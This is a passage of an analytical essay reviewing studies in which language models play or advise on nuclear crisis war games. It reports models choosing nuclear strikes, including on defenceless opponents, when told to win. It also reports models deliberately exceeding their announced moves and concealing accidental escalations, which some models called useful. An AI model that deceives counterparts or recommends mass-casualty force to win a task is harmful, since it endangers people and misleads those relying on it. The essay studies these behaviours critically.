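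One comparison seems to support the critics. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Payne connects this with Lebow's argument that credibility can embolden as well as restrain. GPT-5.2 also rated its copy as credible, but that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The scenarios may account for the difference, since there was only one game of each, and Claude's was about a rising power challenging a declining one while GPT-5.2's was about holding an alliance together.

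The results also give little support to the simplest version of the rational account, in which threats work more often when they come from a side that usually carries them out. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and usually followed through. Opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's, though Claude made too few threats to rule out a real difference.

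### Forecasts and wishful thinking

If Lebow and Stein's account applied to these agents, models under pressure would forecast too little resistance. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the opponent's actual moves, in points on Payne's scale. A positive average error means the model forecast more restraint than the opponent showed.

| Model | Average size of error | Average error | Opponent underestimated by 200 points or more |
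|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |

On average, only GPT-5.2's forecasts leaned towards restraint. Claude's hardly leaned either way, and Gemini's overestimated the aggression it faced. If wishful thinking were general, all three models' forecasts would have leaned towards restraint on average.

Payne also reports an "optimism bias" of 135 to 179 points for every model, but this figure includes only the turns on which the model underestimated its opponent. A forecaster that is 100 points too high half the time and 100 points too low the other half has no bias on average, but it would appear to have a bias of 100 points if a researcher counted only the low forecasts. Achen and Snidal found a larger version of this mistake in studies of deterrence failures.

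Even GPT-5.2's lean is hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Conventional actions are mostly 10 points apart and nuclear ones 50 to 150, so a few unforeseen nuclear moves could produce most of an average error of 43 points.

GPT-5.2's optimism also doesn't fit Lebow and Stein's account, in which overconfident leaders attack. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 predicted restraint, held back and lost. It may have assumed that other players resembled it. When Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude's own notes describe a deliberate strategy. This looks more like the unmotivated bias Jervis described.

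Payne's published records allow a better test because they contain each side's forecasts and territorial position at every turn. If models that were losing predicted more restraint from their opponents than models that were winning did, after the same recent moves by the opponent, that would show that need had changed their beliefs.

### What changed at a deadline

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Its median peak action was 175 (forward deployment of nuclear weapons) in open-ended games and 900 (between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning) in deadline games. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games.

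Escalation was a reasonable gamble under the rules, because Payne's victory conditions subtracted nothing for cities destroyed. It therefore need not show the loss of judgement under pressure that the critics expect of leaders. If a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0, a player who is behind on the last turn is certain to get 0 by showing restraint. A nuclear strike with a 30 per cent chance of reversing the result is worth 0.3, so the player strikes. If the strike also had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war worth −20, it would be worth 0.3 − 2 = −1.7, and the same player would hold back.

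GPT-5.2's written reasoning is consistent with a gamble to avoid defeat. Fifteen turns into a contest for mineral deposits, with no turns left to recover, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous and could invite retaliation. It went ahead anyway, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". King's College London's *shall we play a game* reproduces another passage, in which the model called its risk acceptance "high but rational under existential stakes". Like a minister's memoirs, a model's explanation may not describe how the decision was made, but this one doesn't appear to play down the danger.

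GPT-5.2 also showed more restraint than a player interested only in winning might have. It never chose strategic nuclear war, and when it ordered several tactical strikes in one game, it limited them to military targets. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, contributed to this restraint, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, GPT-5.2 kept the values it learned in training even when a deadline led it to act against them.

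GPT-5.2's opponents made the clearer mistake by relying on its record of restraint and giving too little weight to how a deadline changed its incentives. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings just before a devastating attack. Israeli analysts had reasoned similarly about Hamas before October 2023. An opponent that had worked through GPT-5.2's payoffs would have been more careful.

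The deadline's effect is uncertain because the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways. In one, the models received intelligence that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat meant the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. However, Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the deadline was not enforced and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

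The scoring also encouraged nuclear use because, until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a strategic nuclear threat gained no more territory than a lesser one. This rule may have contributed to the most widely reported result, that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games.

Payne's leader profiles may also have influenced the models. Beta's leader was "unpredictable" and "cunning", and Alpha's intelligence briefing described his tolerance for risk as dangerously high. Gemini often wrote of unpredictability as a tool, an idea it could have taken from the profile. But the models kept their distinctive styles when they changed sides, so the profiles cannot fully explain those styles. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had found similar differences in 2025 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by exploiting a partner that cooperates. Gemini exploited cooperative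 partners, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

At the nuclear level, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into an action up to three steps more severe. Only the player responsible learned that this was an accident. At least one such accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule because accidents only made actions more severe. Three moves in the tournament reached strategic nuclear war, and two of them were accidents. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 725 and 950, and the rule raised both to 1,000. If those choices were its highest in the two games, removing the accidents lowers its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175.

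No model told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne sees this as the attribution error that states make about one another, but the inference may have been sound. If an opponent deliberately exceeds its signal on 18 per cent of turns and accidents account for another 7 per cent, a player that treats every surprise as deliberate is right in 72 per cent of cases. It is harder to excuse the players that had accidents and did not disclose them, although an opponent had no way to check an apology. Some models wrote that an accident had usefully made them look more dangerous.

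### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested language models without an opponent or scoring. Their benchmark contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each scenario, a model recommends one course of action to a state. In the escalation scenarios, the options are to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options randomly reordered each time.

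Models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of escalation responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of responses. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they cannot say whether these rates are high.

GPT-5.2 was also tested in this study. Adding statements that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible increased its rate of nuclear options by 4.2 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the change in Payne's deadline games. The formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that alarming language alone did not produce that change.

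The identity of the state being advised mattered more. On average, the eight models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The models may be following what they have learned about each country's doctrine, and a sample of their answers shows some reasoning of this kind. For example, a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

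The most important result for the deterrence debate is that a model often gave different answers when given the same prompt again. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | All five answers matched | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
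| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The models' answers are much more consistent than random guesses would be. A model that picked at random among five options would give five matching answers on one prompt in 625. A model that chose its favourite option 85 per cent of the time would pick it all five times on about 44 per cent of prompts, which is close to the observed average. Models therefore seem to favour certain options without always choosing them.

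An agent that maximises expected utility and strictly prefers one option should choose it every time. If it is indifferent between two options, it may alternate, so variation in a model's choices does not prove that it lacks stable preferences. Researchers could test for indifference by adding a small penalty to one option. An indifferent agent would then always choose the other, while an erratic one would choose it somewhat more often. A defender's threat can only change the odds that an erratic agent attacks.

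Payne's 21 games are also limited evidence because a replay of the same game might end differently. Chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, since its peak was at most 450 in every game without a deadline and at least 450 in every game with one. But chance could easily explain the result of a single game, such as the one Claude played against itself.

### Attacking when nobody can resist

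In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested what models do when nothing deters them. A model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest for resources. The state's opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and a launch wins the game at once. The prompt says that the leadership "expects you to WIN" and does not mention civilians or ethics. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which a model launched, first with an English prompt and then with a Japanese one.

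| Model | Losing badly | Tied | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

These results separate need from wishful thinking, which the histories could not do. The rules set the chance of resistance at zero, so a model had no risk to underestimate. Yet in English, Opus launched in 90 per cent of runs when losing and in none when tied or ahead. A rational agent that gave some weight to the people it would kill could behave like this, attacking only when it had enough to gain. Haiku does not fit the pattern, because it launched most often when tied.

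The effect of language is harder to reconcile with stable values. The payoffs were the same in English and Japanese, much as the death tolls were the same in both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Touchent found that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Sonnet was winning easily and had an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and in 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty and millions of lives.

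The instruction to reason in English itself had a large effect. Without it, Sonnet launched in only 40 per cent of runs with the same English prompt. A Claude model translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed to the main results, but they cannot explain the difference between the two rates for the same English prompt.

GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition of Touchent's experiment, although it had been the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games. Touchent's scenario had no future rounds and no possible retaliation, and the prompt included an instruction to win. Trhlik and colleagues found that model behaviour was similarly sensitive to setting in situations other than crises.

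Models may also be more cautious when they forecast a conflict than when they act in a simulated one. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), models answered questions about a real conflict involving Iran. They judged nuclear threats plausible but a nuclear detonation highly unlikely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the deterrence argument that nuclear use would guarantee Iran's destruction. Some models still overpredicted escalation, for example by forecasting Iran's formal withdrawal from its non-proliferation commitments.

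### Learning strategy from the strategists

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games between models provide data about models, not people. War-gamers use human players to study human judgement, and a model cannot replace those players. Panda and Reddie also offer a reason why models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. To make their threats credible, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn from the exaggeration and seldom from the doubts.

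Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible but not established. If it is right, the models' behavior is weak evidence for either side of the deterrence debate. Payne found that the models wrote about credibility, commitment and spirals without specific instruction, and he took this as support for Schelling and Jervis. But the models had probably learned from texts by and about both men. An agent that repeats a theory's arguments, or acts on them, gives little independent evidence that the theory is true of people. Its behavior may still help a government anticipate how that agent would respond to a threat.
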